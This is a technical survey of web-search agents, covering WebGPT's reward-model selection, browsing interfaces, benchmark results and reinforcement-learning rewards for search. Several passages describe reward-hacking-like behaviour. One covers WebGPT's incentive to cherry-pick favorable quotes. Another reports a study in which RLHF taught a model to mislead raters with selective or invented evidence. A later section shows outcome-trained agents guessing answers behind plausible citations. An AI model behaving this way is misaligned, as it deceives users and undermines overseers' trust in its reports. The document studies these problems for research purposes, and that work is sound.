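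$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}, \qquad \text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty). The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and more selection after that makes the answers worse. Best-of-64 has a KL of about 3.2 nats, compared with WebGPT's 12 for reinforcement learning.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than selection for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL to compare the two. The difference in KL therefore doesn't mean that reinforcement learning optimized four times as hard. In their setup, the KL penalty also had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, although they suspect this depends on the settings. If it holds for WebGPT, the decision to stop at 12 nats may have mattered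 more than the penalty.

### The incentive to choose convincing references

Nakano and colleagues worry that WebGPT might cherry-pick, choosing convincing quotes over representative ones. This concern would remain even if the reward model predicted raters' choices perfectly.

Suppose the question is whether a certain supplement improves sleep, and the model has opened five pages. Two report a benefit, and three report better-controlled trials that found none. The model could quote only the two favorable pages and answer yes, or quote all five and answer that the supplement probably doesn't work. The first answer is clear, and every sentence in it follows from a genuine quote, so it would score 100% for both citation recall and citation precision.

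A rater comparing two answers can at least mark down one that omits unfavorable quotes found in the other. The reward model can't do this because it scores one answer at a time. Its input includes neither the other answer nor the pages that WebGPT opened but didn't quote. It may learn to score one-sided answers lower, but it can't determine what a particular answer omitted.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not that WebGPT responded to it. The "early signs" that Nakano and colleagues report are WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question. OpenAI's announcement adds that a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick sources, so citations will eventually not be enough to judge accuracy.

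### The question-stance experiment

Nakano and colleagues tested how much the wording of a question influenced WebGPT's answers. They took 10 conspiracy theories and 10 common misconceptions, and for each wrote one skeptical question, one neutral question, and one that assumed the belief was true. For the moon landing, they asked whether it could really be fake, when it happened, and why the government faked it. Three WebGPT models answered all 60 questions. The researchers counted an answer as inaccurate if more than about a quarter of its main claims couldn't easily be verified.

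Questions that assumed a false belief seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, in models of every size. The WebGPT paper calls this evidence only suggestive because there were so few questions. The wording had no clear effect on whether answers affirmed or refuted the belief. All three models refuted the beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and this tendency was stronger in the larger models.

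This is weak support for the claim about cherry-picking. The experiment measured the accuracy and stance of the answers, but not whether the models had passed over better evidence, which would require looking at the pages they opened and didn't quote. It also didn't include a model without selection by the reward model, so it can't show that the reward was responsible. A question about why the government faked the moon landing may instead lead to searches that return pages by people who believe it did.

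One result points the other way, because the model with the most reward-model selection also refuted false beliefs most often. It was also the largest model, and its size may explain the result. The three models used best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 selection in order of size, so the design can't separate the effect of selection from that of size.

In a smaller case study in the same appendix, Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers from the imitation model to "What does a wedding look like?". Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. The answer the reward model scored highest, which best-of-64 would have returned, acknowledged that weddings vary but still assumed an American reader, noting that there is no typical *American* wedding.

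### Later evidence, and a proposed remedy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that human approval can reward misleading arguments. A model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People had three minutes and the full passage to decide which answer was right. After the model was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model based on human judgments, people accepted its answers 6 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted its answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after.

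Some of the arguments for wrong answers relied on cherry-picked fragments of the passage, and others on invented evidence. WebGPT's quote matching rules out invented quotes but not selective ones. Wen and colleagues also trained a model with actual correctness as the reward, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. That makes the flawed reward a likely cause, which the question-stance experiment couldn't establish. However, the task was different and the model was small, with 7 billion parameters.

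Ordinary users may be easier to impress than OpenAI's raters. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people compared answers from two anonymous search-connected models. They fitted the votes with a sigmoid formula like the one above, adding terms for features of the answers. In a sample of roughly 800 conversations, the coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant citations. People seemed to like citations whether or not they supported anything. The result is a correlation, and these users, unlike OpenAI's raters, had not been told to check each claim. But a developer who trained a model on such votes would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

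Nakano and colleagues propose debate as a remedy, with models learning to find evidence both for and against a claim. In the supplement example, one model would quote the two favorable pages and its opponent would quote the three unfavorable trials. The judge would then see the evidence that the one-sided answer omitted, without having to search for it. Leaving out strong contrary evidence would become a poor strategy because the opponent could produce it. The proposal depends on the opponent finding that evidence and the judge weighing it properly, and WebGPT did not include a debate system.

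### How training has changed

Few recent search agents learn to browse mainly from human demonstrations and comparisons, as WebGPT did. The *Deep research System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks to teach deep research, an agent that writes long cited reports, to search, click and scroll. During training, a language model graded the agent's responses. It compared some with a known correct answer and graded responses to open-ended tasks using a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response.

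*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that published research agents are typically trained only on whether the final answer is correct. This removes the human rater, whom a model might learn to impress, but it also leaves references unchecked unless the developer adds a check. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adds one by combining a rubric score, which has the largest weight, with smaller rewards for format, for using the search tools enough, and for how well the cited sources support each claim.

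Training no longer requires the live web either. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent entirely on stored collections of pages that imitate web search, with questions and grading criteria written by another agent. This cut the waiting time for searches 233-fold, and agents trained this way did as well on the real web as agents trained there. Ai2 published *Introducing DR Tulu 2* on 1 December 2026.

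Replacing the rater with a model judge doesn't by itself remove the incentive to cherry-pick. A judge that checks each claim against its cited source would give the one-sided supplement answer full marks, just as WebGPT's raters might have. A rubric could catch the omission if it required the answer to mention the trials that found no benefit, but its writer would have to know about those trials first.

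## How today's agents open, search and keep web pages

Unlike WebGPT, most current agents follow ReAct and keep every command and result in the context. A hard question can take dozens of searches, and that many full pages would fill the context, so the interface has to limit how much of each page the model receives.

The main designs differ in what enters the context, when the extraction happens, and whether the agent can consult the page again.

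| Design | What enters the context | Time of extraction | Consulting the page again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets only | Titles, addresses and short extracts | During the search | Impossible |
| Visit-and-read | One passage or summary per visit | During the visit | Takes a second visit |
| Open-and-find | A window of the page, then matches for a search term | While the page is open | Takes reopening the page |
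| Stored-page workspace | A file name and length, then whatever the agent looks up | At any later step | Takes a search of the saved file |
| Search programs | Whatever the program outputs | When a program runs | Possible if the harness keeps the program's data |

To illustrate the differences, suppose an agent is trying to identify a bridge from several clues, and one search result leads to a 900-line page of local history. The agent first needs the year the bridge opened, which is on line 40. Twenty steps later, it needs the name of the contractor who repaired the bridge, which is on line 610.

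### Snippets only, and visit-and-read

With snippets only, the agent can search but can't open pages. Each result gives it a title, a web address and a snippet, which is a short passage copied from the page. The agent can reword its query to try to get a more useful snippet, but it sees the contractor's name only if the search engine includes line 610 in the snippet. Agents that can open pages sometimes rely on snippets alone too, as did the model that got PayPal's chief executive wrong.

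Visit-and-read adds a command for opening a page. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch-then-Explore*, report that most open deep research agents have some form of it. In their version a visit works like this:

1. The agent gives a web address and a goal, such as "find the year the bridge opened".
2. The harness downloads the page and converts it to text.
3. A program picks out the part of the text that best matches the goal, or a second language model summarizes the relevant evidence.
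4. The harness adds that passage or summary to the context and drops the rest of the page.

The agent now has the year. When it needs the contractor's name, it can visit the page again with a new goal. But it never received line 610, so nothing in its context shows that the name is there, and it may well search the web instead. Another drawback of the summarizing version is that the agent receives only another model's paraphrase, not the page's own words.

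### Open-and-find, and the page stack

An open-and-find interface separates choosing a page from extracting information from it. When the agent opens a page, it sees a window of numbered lines. It can then scroll, or search the page for a word and try another if the first fails.

WebGPT's browser was of this kind, and the design is still in use. OpenAI's current developer documentation lists three actions for its web search tool: search, open a page, and find text in a page. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models use a similar browser. According to *OpenAI GPT OSS*, a documentation page from the search company You.com, the harness caches pages during a session, so the model can view another part of a page without a second download.

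Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SearchOS-V1*, explain how such a browser keeps track of where the agent has been. SearchOS is a system of several agents that fill in tables with facts from the web. Its browser stores the text of each page, the current scroll position, and a stack, which is a list with the newest item on top. Every search, opened page and list of matches goes on top of the stack. For the bridge, a run might go as follows:

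1. A search puts a page of numbered results on the stack.
2. `open(3)` opens link 3 in those results, which is the local-history page, and puts that page on top.
3. A find command for "repaired" puts a numbered list of matches on top of the history page.
4. `open(2)` jumps to the line of the second match, which is line 610.
5. `open(9)` is meant for another search result. The browser finds no link 9 on the newer pages, so it works its way down the stack to the results and opens link 9 there.

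The agent can return to earlier results without using a separate "back" command or writing out a web address, which it might get wrong. But the browser uses the most recent page that contains the link number, so if the history page had its own link 9, the agent would get that link instead of the intended search result.

A find command searches only the page the agent is on. If the agent has moved on to other pages by the time it needs the contractor's name, it has to remember which page might contain it, reopen that page and search again. Reopening the page also adds another window of text to the context, even if the browser has a stored copy.

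SearchOS saves evidence for the agent, whereas WebGPT's agent had to save its own with a quote command. After each browser result, a smaller model proposes values for the table. The harness accepts a value only if it belongs to a cell and the harness can find the supporting passage in the result. It then stores the passage with its web address. SearchOS scored higher than the five other systems Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested, but it also has shared memory, a different way of scheduling its agents and 280 prewritten search procedures, so we can learn little about the browser itself from the scores.

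### Saving pages as files

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed the stored-page workspace in August 2026. Their agent saves pages in a folder and looks things up in them later, much as a coding agent searches the files of a software project. It has four commands besides web search:

- `fetch` downloads a page and saves its full text. The agent gets back only the file's location, its length and whether it was already in the folder.
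- `grep` searches the saved files for a word or pattern and returns up to 20 matching lines, with three lines on either side of each unless the agent asks for more or fewer. If the agent doesn't name a file, it searches all of them.
- `read` returns up to 200 lines of one file, starting from a line the agent chooses.
- `list_fetched` lists the saved files.

Because `fetch` adds only a few words to the context, the agent can save pages that might be useful. In the bridge example, it saves the history page, searches it for "opened", and moves on to other pages. When it later needs to find the contractor, it searches the whole folder for "repair" or "contractor", so it doesn't have to remember which page, if any, had the information.

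This kind of search matches characters, not meaning. If the history page described the work as a "restoration", a search for "repair" would miss it. For this reason, Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest adding indexes of the names and structure in each page.

### The same agent with five interfaces

To find out whether the interface matters, Liu, Chen and colleagues kept the models, search engine and harness the same and changed only the commands for opening and reading pages. They tested five interfaces: snippets only, two forms of visit-and-read, open-and-find, and the stored-page workspace. An agent could take up to 300 steps per question, and its full history stayed in the context.

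Their main test used 200 questions drawn at random from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions written to have short answers that are hard to find online. The table gives the results for the weakest of their three models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Interface | Accuracy, weakest model | Accuracy, strongest model | Searches per question (weakest / strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|
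| Snippets only | 27.5% | 62.0% | 70 / 101 |
| Visit, matching passage | 30.5% | 63.5% | 60 / 70 |
| Visit, summary | 37.5% | 64.0% | 59 / 81 |
| Open-and-find | 42.0% | 66.0% | 58 / 61 |
| Stored-page workspace | 44.5% | 70.5% | 58 / 67 |

The third model produced the same ranking. Opening pages clearly helped the weakest model, whose accuracy rose by 17 points, or 34 questions, between the first row and the last. Agents without page access also searched more, because an agent that can't get a fact out of a page it has found can do little except search again.

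The advantage of the workspace over open-and-find is much less certain. It was 2.5 points on the weakest model, 2 on the middle one and 4.5 on the strongest, or five, four and nine questions out of 200. At an accuracy of around 44%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the two smaller gaps are well within sampling error and even the largest could be chance. The workspace did better on all three models, which is some evidence in its favor, but weaker evidence than three independent tests because the models answered the same questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues also ran each combination of model and interface three times and reported only the best run, which overstates what a single run would achieve and favors interfaces whose results vary a lot.

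The workspace had no such lead on WideSearch, a set of 200 tables to fill in from many pages. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on complete rows. With the weakest model, visiting pages for a summary scored 35.5 and the workspace scored 34.3. With the strongest, the scores were 51.5 and 51.4. A good summary can fill several cells of a table at once, but it may leave out the detail that a BrowseComp question depends on.

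None of these scores measures how well an agent cites its sources. An agent that names the right person but links to an irrelevant page gets full marks on BrowseComp, so a more accurate agent may not cite any better. The strongest model got 62% of the questions right without opening any pages. The experiments on masking, search programs and automatic design score answers and retrieved documents, but they don't check whether a cited page supports a claim either.

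### Did the agents go back to their pages?

Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to agents returning to pages they had left. On BrowseComp, agents with a workspace revisited 12.4 to 19.7% of the pages they had saved, compared with 3.0 to 10.3% for agents using the interfaces that didn't keep pages. On WideSearch, the figures were 67 to 76% and less than 9%, respectively.

The WideSearch figures probably overstate how often agents read a page twice. The weakest model saved about 11 pages per table and looked things up in them 12 times, but reading 71% of those pages at least twice would have taken at least 15 lookups. The measure therefore seems to count a page as revisited if the agent saves it, saves another one, and only then reads the first. The agents could collect pages first and read them later, which is still a real difference in how they worked, but it isn't the same as going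 back to recover something they had missed. WideSearch is also where returning to pages helped least, if at all.

They then removed parts of the workspace to see which mattered. With the weakest model, BrowseComp accuracy fell from 44.5 to 37.0% without `grep` and to 39.5% without `read`. It also fell to 39.5% when the agent kept both commands but could search only one saved page at a time. That is lower than the 42.0% for open-and-find, which doesn't keep pages. The restricted agent made about eight more web searches per question. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that saved pages are worth having only if the agent can search them together.

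That conclusion is doubtful because the agents hardly ever searched across pages. The weakest model did so on only 15 of the 200 BrowseComp questions (7.5%), yet it got ten fewer right without the ability. The middle model did so on only five questions (2.5%) but got 14 fewer right, a drop of seven points, so most of its loss must have some other cause. One cause, as Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the harness enforced the restriction by refusing commands, which wasted some of the agents' steps. Chance may also explain part of the loss. The experiment is decent evidence that agents need a way to locate text in long pages, but weak evidence that they need to search many pages at once.

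Agents with open-and-find used their find command even less. On BrowseComp they opened 5 to 9.5 pages per question but issued only 0.8 to 1.9 find commands. With the workspace, the same models made 6.7 to 11.5 lookups per question. Liu, Chen and colleagues had not trained the models on any of the interfaces, and such training could change how often they use find. People trying out the Chinese WebGPT browser also rarely used its find command.

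### Removing old results from the context

A workspace keeps page text out of the context until the agent asks for it. Another approach lets the text in and removes it later. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested a simple version, called observation masking, in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026). Search results and page text made up over 85% of the context in the runs they examined, so most of the space can be saved there.

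Their harness keeps the agent's reasoning and commands but replaces older results with a placeholder. At step $t$, the context contains, in place of each earlier result $o_i$,

$$m_i(o_i) = \begin{cases} o_i & \text{if } i \ge t - K \text{ or } o_i \text{ is an error message} \\ \text{placeholder} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $K$ is the number of recent steps to keep, which was 5 in all their experiments. Error messages stay so that the agent can learn from a badly formed command. The placeholder records which command the agent issued but not what came back.

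The pages are numbered and stored outside the context, so the agent can reopen one by number or search inside it without downloading it again. In the bridge example, the text of the history page would no longer be in the context when the agent needed to identify the contractor, but the agent could still search the stored copy for "repair".

Most of the tests used BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of web pages, so testers can change the retriever, the program that finds pages for a query. The tests on GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch used the live web.

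| Model | Test | Accuracy without masking | With masking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | BrowseComp-Plus | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | BrowseComp-Plus | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | xBench-DeepSearch | 70.0% | 78.0% | +8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GAIA | 72.8% | 68.0% | −4.8 |

The BrowseComp-Plus rows all use the best of three retrievers. With the weakest, masking added 2.7 to 6.6 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that masking helps most when the retriever finds the right pages but the model has trouble picking out the evidence. A poor retriever finds less evidence to pick out. A strong model can ignore irrelevant text by itself, so masking mainly risks removing something it would have used.

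The individual questions fit this account. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, masking corrected about three wrong answers for every right answer it made wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B the ratio was about one to one, so accuracy changed by only 0.1 points even though masking changed many answers in both directions. But a model's accuracy without masking is only a rough guide to how masking will affect it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max started at 80.5%, almost level with Tongyi-DeepResearch, but gained 3.8 points while Tongyi lost 1.1. Zhang, Xu and colleagues say their account is descriptive and not predictive.

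They also looked at whether the models were using the old results at all. Attention is how a model weights earlier text as it produces each new token. At the start of a reasoning step, past reasoning received 53.7% of the attention and past results only 25.6%, most of it on recent ones. When agents reopened a page, it was usually the latest or the first, and seldom one from the middle of the run. These patterns explain why deleting old results often does little damage, though a small amount of attention could still fall on a line the model needs.

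Masking also made the agents search for longer. With masking, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B issued 53.5 more commands per question, and GPT-OSS-120B issued 68.7 more for practically no gain. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra searching rather than from a cleaner context.

Masking creates an additional risk for an agent that has to cite its sources. By the time it writes the answer, the text of any page it opened more than a few steps earlier is gone, so it has to reopen the page or rely on its own notes of what the page contained.

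### Writing programs to search

In the designs so far, the agent issues a command and the harness controls how much of the output to show. An agent that can write code can control this itself, by writing a short program that runs searches, discards what it doesn't need and prints the rest. Only the printed text enters the context.

In February 2026, Anthropic added dynamic filtering to the search tools for its Claude models. Claude now writes code to filter search results before they enter the context. With the basic version, every result goes into the context, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports that filtering raised BrowseComp accuracy from 33.3% to 46.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.3% to 61.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across BrowseComp and a second test, the models read 24% less input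 on average. This didn't always save money, because the models also had to write the filtering code. Price-weighted token use fell for Sonnet but rose for Opus.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, goes further with Search as Code. According to The Decoder, the model writes a Python script that calls ready-made functions to retrieve, filter, deduplicate and rerank results. In *Programmatic Search Agents*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea against simpler interfaces.

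They first checked how much useful evidence a conventional search command found but did not return. The command retrieved pages, filtered and reranked them, and extracted a few passages for the agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, 42.7% of the passages that supported the answer or one of the question's conditions reached the extraction stage but never reached the agent, even after later searches. A language model identified the supporting passages, so the exact figure depends on its judgment.

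To test whether these omissions caused harm, they replayed runs up to a search that had returned no supporting passage. They replaced one returned passage with a supporting passage from the same page and let the agent continue. Success rose by 16.7 percentage points and the number of further searches fell by 64%, compared with continuing from the original results. Adding more supporting evidence made no overall difference when the search had already returned some. So an agent can fail even after retrieving the right page, because it received the wrong part of that page.

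Their code-writing agent has five functions, and any results it stores in a variable remain available to later programs. For the bridge, a simplified program might look like this:

```
a = rerank(retrieve("Elm Bridge history", 20), 10)
b = rerank(retrieve("Elm Bridge repairs", 20), 10)
pool = dedupe(a + b, "doc_id")
notes = extract(pool, "When did the bridge open?", 5)
notes
```

The first two lines each run a search for up to 20 pages and keep the best ten. The third merges the two lists and removes duplicates. The fourth extracts up to five passages about the opening, and the last line adds them to the context. This example doesn't need the fifth function, `filter`. To find the contractor later, the agent can call `extract` on `pool` again with a different instruction, without searching again.

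Qian and colleagues compared this code-writing agent with two others. The query agent could only issue queries to the fixed search command. The step-by-step agent had the same five functions and stored results as the code-writing agent, but had to wait for the output of one stage before starting the next. On BrowseComp-Plus, averaged over five models, the query agent answered 47.90% of the questions correctly, the step-by-step agent 48.12% and the code-writing agent 55.45%. On a second set of 300 questions, the averages were 77.53%, 79.73% and 81.53%. The code-writing agent also finished with a shorter context than the other two for every model on both tests.

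Much of the advantage of code over step-by-step calls on BrowseComp-Plus comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, which scored 23.25% with step-by-step calls and 48.43% with code. Without it, the average gap shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.9. GPT-5.6-Luna did slightly better with step-by-step calls, at 52.89% against 52.41%. Code beat plain queries more consistently, by at least 3.7 points for every model.

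The Qwen result also shows that measuring retrieval alone can be misleading. With step-by-step calls, the model found 68.02% of the pages known to support the answers, more than with either other interface, but gave the fewest correct answers.

Agents that write programs to search seem to need room for trial and error. Qian and colleagues tested agents on 128 questions with different limits on the number of decisions. With 30 or more decisions, the code-writing agent scored 12 to 13 points higher than the one using plain queries. With ten, it scored lower, at 35.16% against 39.06%. The same limit also doesn't mean the same amount of work, because a program that runs several searches counts as one decision.

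### Letting a model design the interface

People designed all of these interfaces and chose the commands by hand. An, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Let Agents Design How They Search*, had a language model do the designing, with a method called SearchWeaver that they published in October 2026. An interface here has three parts: files prepared in advance, such as an index; the search tools; and the instructions for using them. SearchWeaver looks for the interface $\phi$ that gives the highest average score on a set of practice questions $Q$:

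$$\phi^* = \underset{\phi}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} R\big(f(q; C, \phi),\, q\big)$$

Here $f$ is the search agent, $C$ is a fixed collection of documents, and $R$ scores the agent's output. The agent itself doesn't change. The search for a better interface goes in rounds:

1. The agent, GPT-5.4-nano, answers the practice questions with the current interface.
2. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the full record of each run, the scores and a list of the documents that contain the evidence.
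3. It writes a new interface, and the agent tries the practice questions again.
4. After ten rounds, An and colleagues keep the interface with the best score and test it on new questions.

They started from a basic interface in which the agent searches and reads the raw files with ordinary terminal commands. On BrowseComp-Plus, they used 30 questions for practice and 800 for testing. Accuracy rose from 71.6% with the basic interface to 78.4% with the new one.

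The winning interface has an index of page titles and a tool with four functions. `search` returns snippets and a long ranked list of titles, `pages` finds the files for a given name, `locate` finds passages in one file, and `verify` identifies lines that may be relevant to each clue. The agent's instructions are to check every clue against the source before answering.

One test question asks for a band formed by a musician who had been in two other bands, one with a human organ in its name and one with a flower. He had also had triple bypass surgery and done voice acting. The agent searched for the full question, and the musician King Diamond was 56th in the list of titles. A search command that returned only the top five or ten results would have missed him. The agent then found the lines about his earlier bands (Brainstorm and Black Rose), his surgery and his voice work. It opened the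 page for his band Mercyful Fate and confirmed that it formed in 1981. Its answer gave a file and line number for each clue, but An and colleagues scored only the band's name, so their results don't show whether such references are generally right.

Better instructions account for a good part of the gain. When An and colleagues ran the same procedure but allowed changes only to the instructions, accuracy reached 75.6%. The new files and tools added another 2.8 points, or about 22 of the 800 questions, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers removed the files, the tools and the directions for using them from the finished interface, accuracy fell to 72.5%.

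The new tools could use a keyword search engine and one that matches texts by meaning, while the basic interface and the instructions-only version had neither. The 2.8 points therefore reflect better search engines as well as better design. Search engines alone don't explain everything, because an existing hand-designed interface that combines search by meaning with terminal commands reached only 73.1%.

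The interface optimized for GPT-5.4-nano also helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 73.9% with it and 60.9% with the basic interface. Gemini gained more than GPT-5.4-nano did, but it also scored 69.6% with the best hand-designed alternative.

An and colleagues ran SearchWeaver separately on four further document collections, where the task was to rank documents by relevance, and it produced a different interface for each. In biology, for instance, the tool searches only the folder for the question's topic, while in earth science the agent explores with terminal commands and uses the search engines only to build its final list. The average ranking score rose from 45.7 to 55.0 out of 100. In economics, however, the instructions-only version scored higher than the one with new tools, at 41.8 against 38.3.

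All of these collections were fixed, so SearchWeaver could index every title in advance. That isn't practical for the live web, where pages change and new ones appear all the time. An and colleagues did not test how soon an interface would need updating as its documents changed.

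## What reinforcement learning on search tools teaches

WebGPT learned from people's comparisons of its answers. Most published search agents now learn from an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a correct answer based on evidence the agent found.

### Search-R1

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia. The instructions tell the model to reason whenever it gets new information, to search as often as it wants, and to answer once it needs nothing more. An attempt at a question goes like this:

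1. The model writes some reasoning, then a query between two tags.
2. The harness pauses the model at the closing tag, runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and adds the top three passages to the context.
3. The model continues from there, with more reasoning and either another query or a final answer. If it produces neither, the harness inserts a line asking it to rethink.
4. A program compares the final answer with the known one. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

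The model searched more as training went on, even though this reward has no term for searching. During the first 100 training steps, its outputs became shorter as it dropped filler words. After that, its reward and its number of searches rose together.

The best version, with 7 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer to 43.1% of questions, averaged over seven question sets. A model of the same size with fixed retrieval averaged 30.4%. Jin and colleagues trained the same model by reinforcement learning without a search engine, and it averaged 27.6%. On TriviaQA, the model without search got 53.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the one with search, so a model can earn much of this reward from memory.

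### Training only on the model's own words

The text of an attempt contains the model's reasoning, its queries and the Wikipedia passages that the search engine returned. If reinforcement learning applied to the whole text, it would also train the model to produce those passages, which it never has to write.

Jin and colleagues therefore exclude retrieved text from the loss. Leaving out some details that keep the updates small, training increases

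$$\sum_i \hat{A}_i \sum_t I_{i,t} \, \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$, $c_{i,t}$ is the context before it, and $\hat{A}_i$ measures how good the attempt was. The mask $I_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens the model produced and 0 for retrieved ones. The model still reads the passages, because they are part of the context. Without the mask, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 43.1% to 34.3%, a bigger loss than many changes to a search agent's interface cause.

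### Scoring attempts against one another

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since some questions are easy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) deals with this by having the model attempt the same question $G$ times and scoring each attempt against the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\hat{A}_i$ is its advantage. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Every token the model produced in the attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct attempt with a positive advantage began with two useless searches, training makes those searches more probable too.

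*ReSearch* (2025) used GRPO to train a search agent without any example reasoning to imitate. Jin and colleagues got their 43.1% with an older method, PPO, which trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. The same starting model scored 35.0% when trained with GRPO. GRPO did slightly better on the other three models they tried, though the reward could collapse after many training steps.

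Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question. Attempt A finds the full evidence and answers correctly, B guesses correctly, and C and D are wrong. The table shows each attempt's advantage with an outcome reward alone, then with an extra 0.5 for finding the full evidence. The attempts and the 0.5 are invented.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with evidence bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
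| A, correct with full evidence | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.35 |
| B, correct by guessing | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.96 |
| D, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.96 |

(The standard deviation here divides by the number of attempts, four, and not by three.)

With the outcome reward, training reinforces the guess exactly as much as the proper search. With the bonus, it reinforces the guess less than the search, but the guess still has a positive advantage because half of the group scored lower.

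The bonus matters more on easy questions. If all four attempts are correct, their outcome rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from those rewards alone. If three of the four also have full evidence, the bonus gives each of those +0.58 and the guess −1.73. An evidence bonus of this size therefore penalizes guessing only on questions where the model already does well.

### A reward for evidence

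*Chaining the Evidence*, from January 2026, introduced a bonus of this sort, called Citation-aware Rubric Rewards. It relies on training questions that consist of many linked clues. Before training, a language model splits each question into single statements, such as "E1 is the birthplace of E2", with placeholders for the names the agent has to find. These statements are the rubric. After each attempt, a model judge checks three things:

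1. Does the final response name everything the statement refers to?
2. Do the pages cited in the response support the statement, with the names filled in?
3. Does the statement connect to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements?

The rubric reward $R_r$ is the share of statements that pass all three checks. The full reward is

$$R = (1 - \alpha)\, R_o + \alpha\, R_o\, \hat{R}_r, \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

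where $R_o$ is the outcome reward and $\hat{R}_r$ is the attempt's rubric reward divided by the highest in its group. A wrong answer gets 0, a correct answer with no supported statements gets 0.7, and the correct answer with the best evidence in its group can get 1. In the example above, with full marks for A and none for B, the advantages would be about 1.31, 0.63, −0.97 and −0.97, close to those with the invented bonus.

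Training compared attempts in groups of eight. A correct guess with no evidence earns 0.7, so its advantage is negative only if the group's average is higher than that, which requires at least five of the other seven attempts to be correct. If exactly five are correct, those five need nearly full marks for evidence. If all seven are correct, only one needs any evidence. This reward therefore still encourages guessing on hard questions, though less strongly.

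#### What the two rewards taught

The experiments changed only the reward and kept the model, the training questions and the search, open and find tools the same, so any differences in the results should come from the reward or from chance. The agents first imitated 832 successful runs by a stronger model, then trained by reinforcement learning with a context of at most 64,000 tokens. The table shows the average accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter agents on four tests, including BrowseComp and GAIA.

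| Training | 64,000-token context | 128,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Imitation, then outcome and rubric reward | 38.2% | 43.0% |

The outcome reward helped at the context length used in training. When the context doubled, the agent trained on outcomes gained only 1.4 points and fell slightly behind the agent trained only by imitation. It had apparently learned to finish quickly. It kept making fewer tool calls late in training, whereas the agent trained with the rubric reward made more after an initial dip. Both methods gave no reward for attempts that ran over the limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain the difference.

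One training question gives a chain of clues from a charity that funds three health organizations to a hospital, a city, the city's buses, a highway and finally a scenic road. The agent has to name who took over the road in the early 1970s. The agent trained on outcomes correctly answered the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, but in its reasoning it tried Ottawa and St. Paul and never identified the city as Kingston, Ontario. The agent trained with the rubric reward identified the charity, the hospital and the city, and cited a source for each.

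The shortcut is hard to detect from the citations. The first agent's explanation links to Wikipedia for the highway, the road and the transfer, and each link may support its sentence. If so, citation recall and precision would both be high, because they measure whether citations support the answer's claims, not whether the agent ignored part of the question.

Shortcuts of this kind fail on harder questions. The agent trained on outcomes was asked for the nationality of a journalist whom a certain spy had helped with a novel. It never identified the spy, settled on the columnist David Ignatius, and answered "American", with citations. The journalist was Godfrey Blunden, an Australian.

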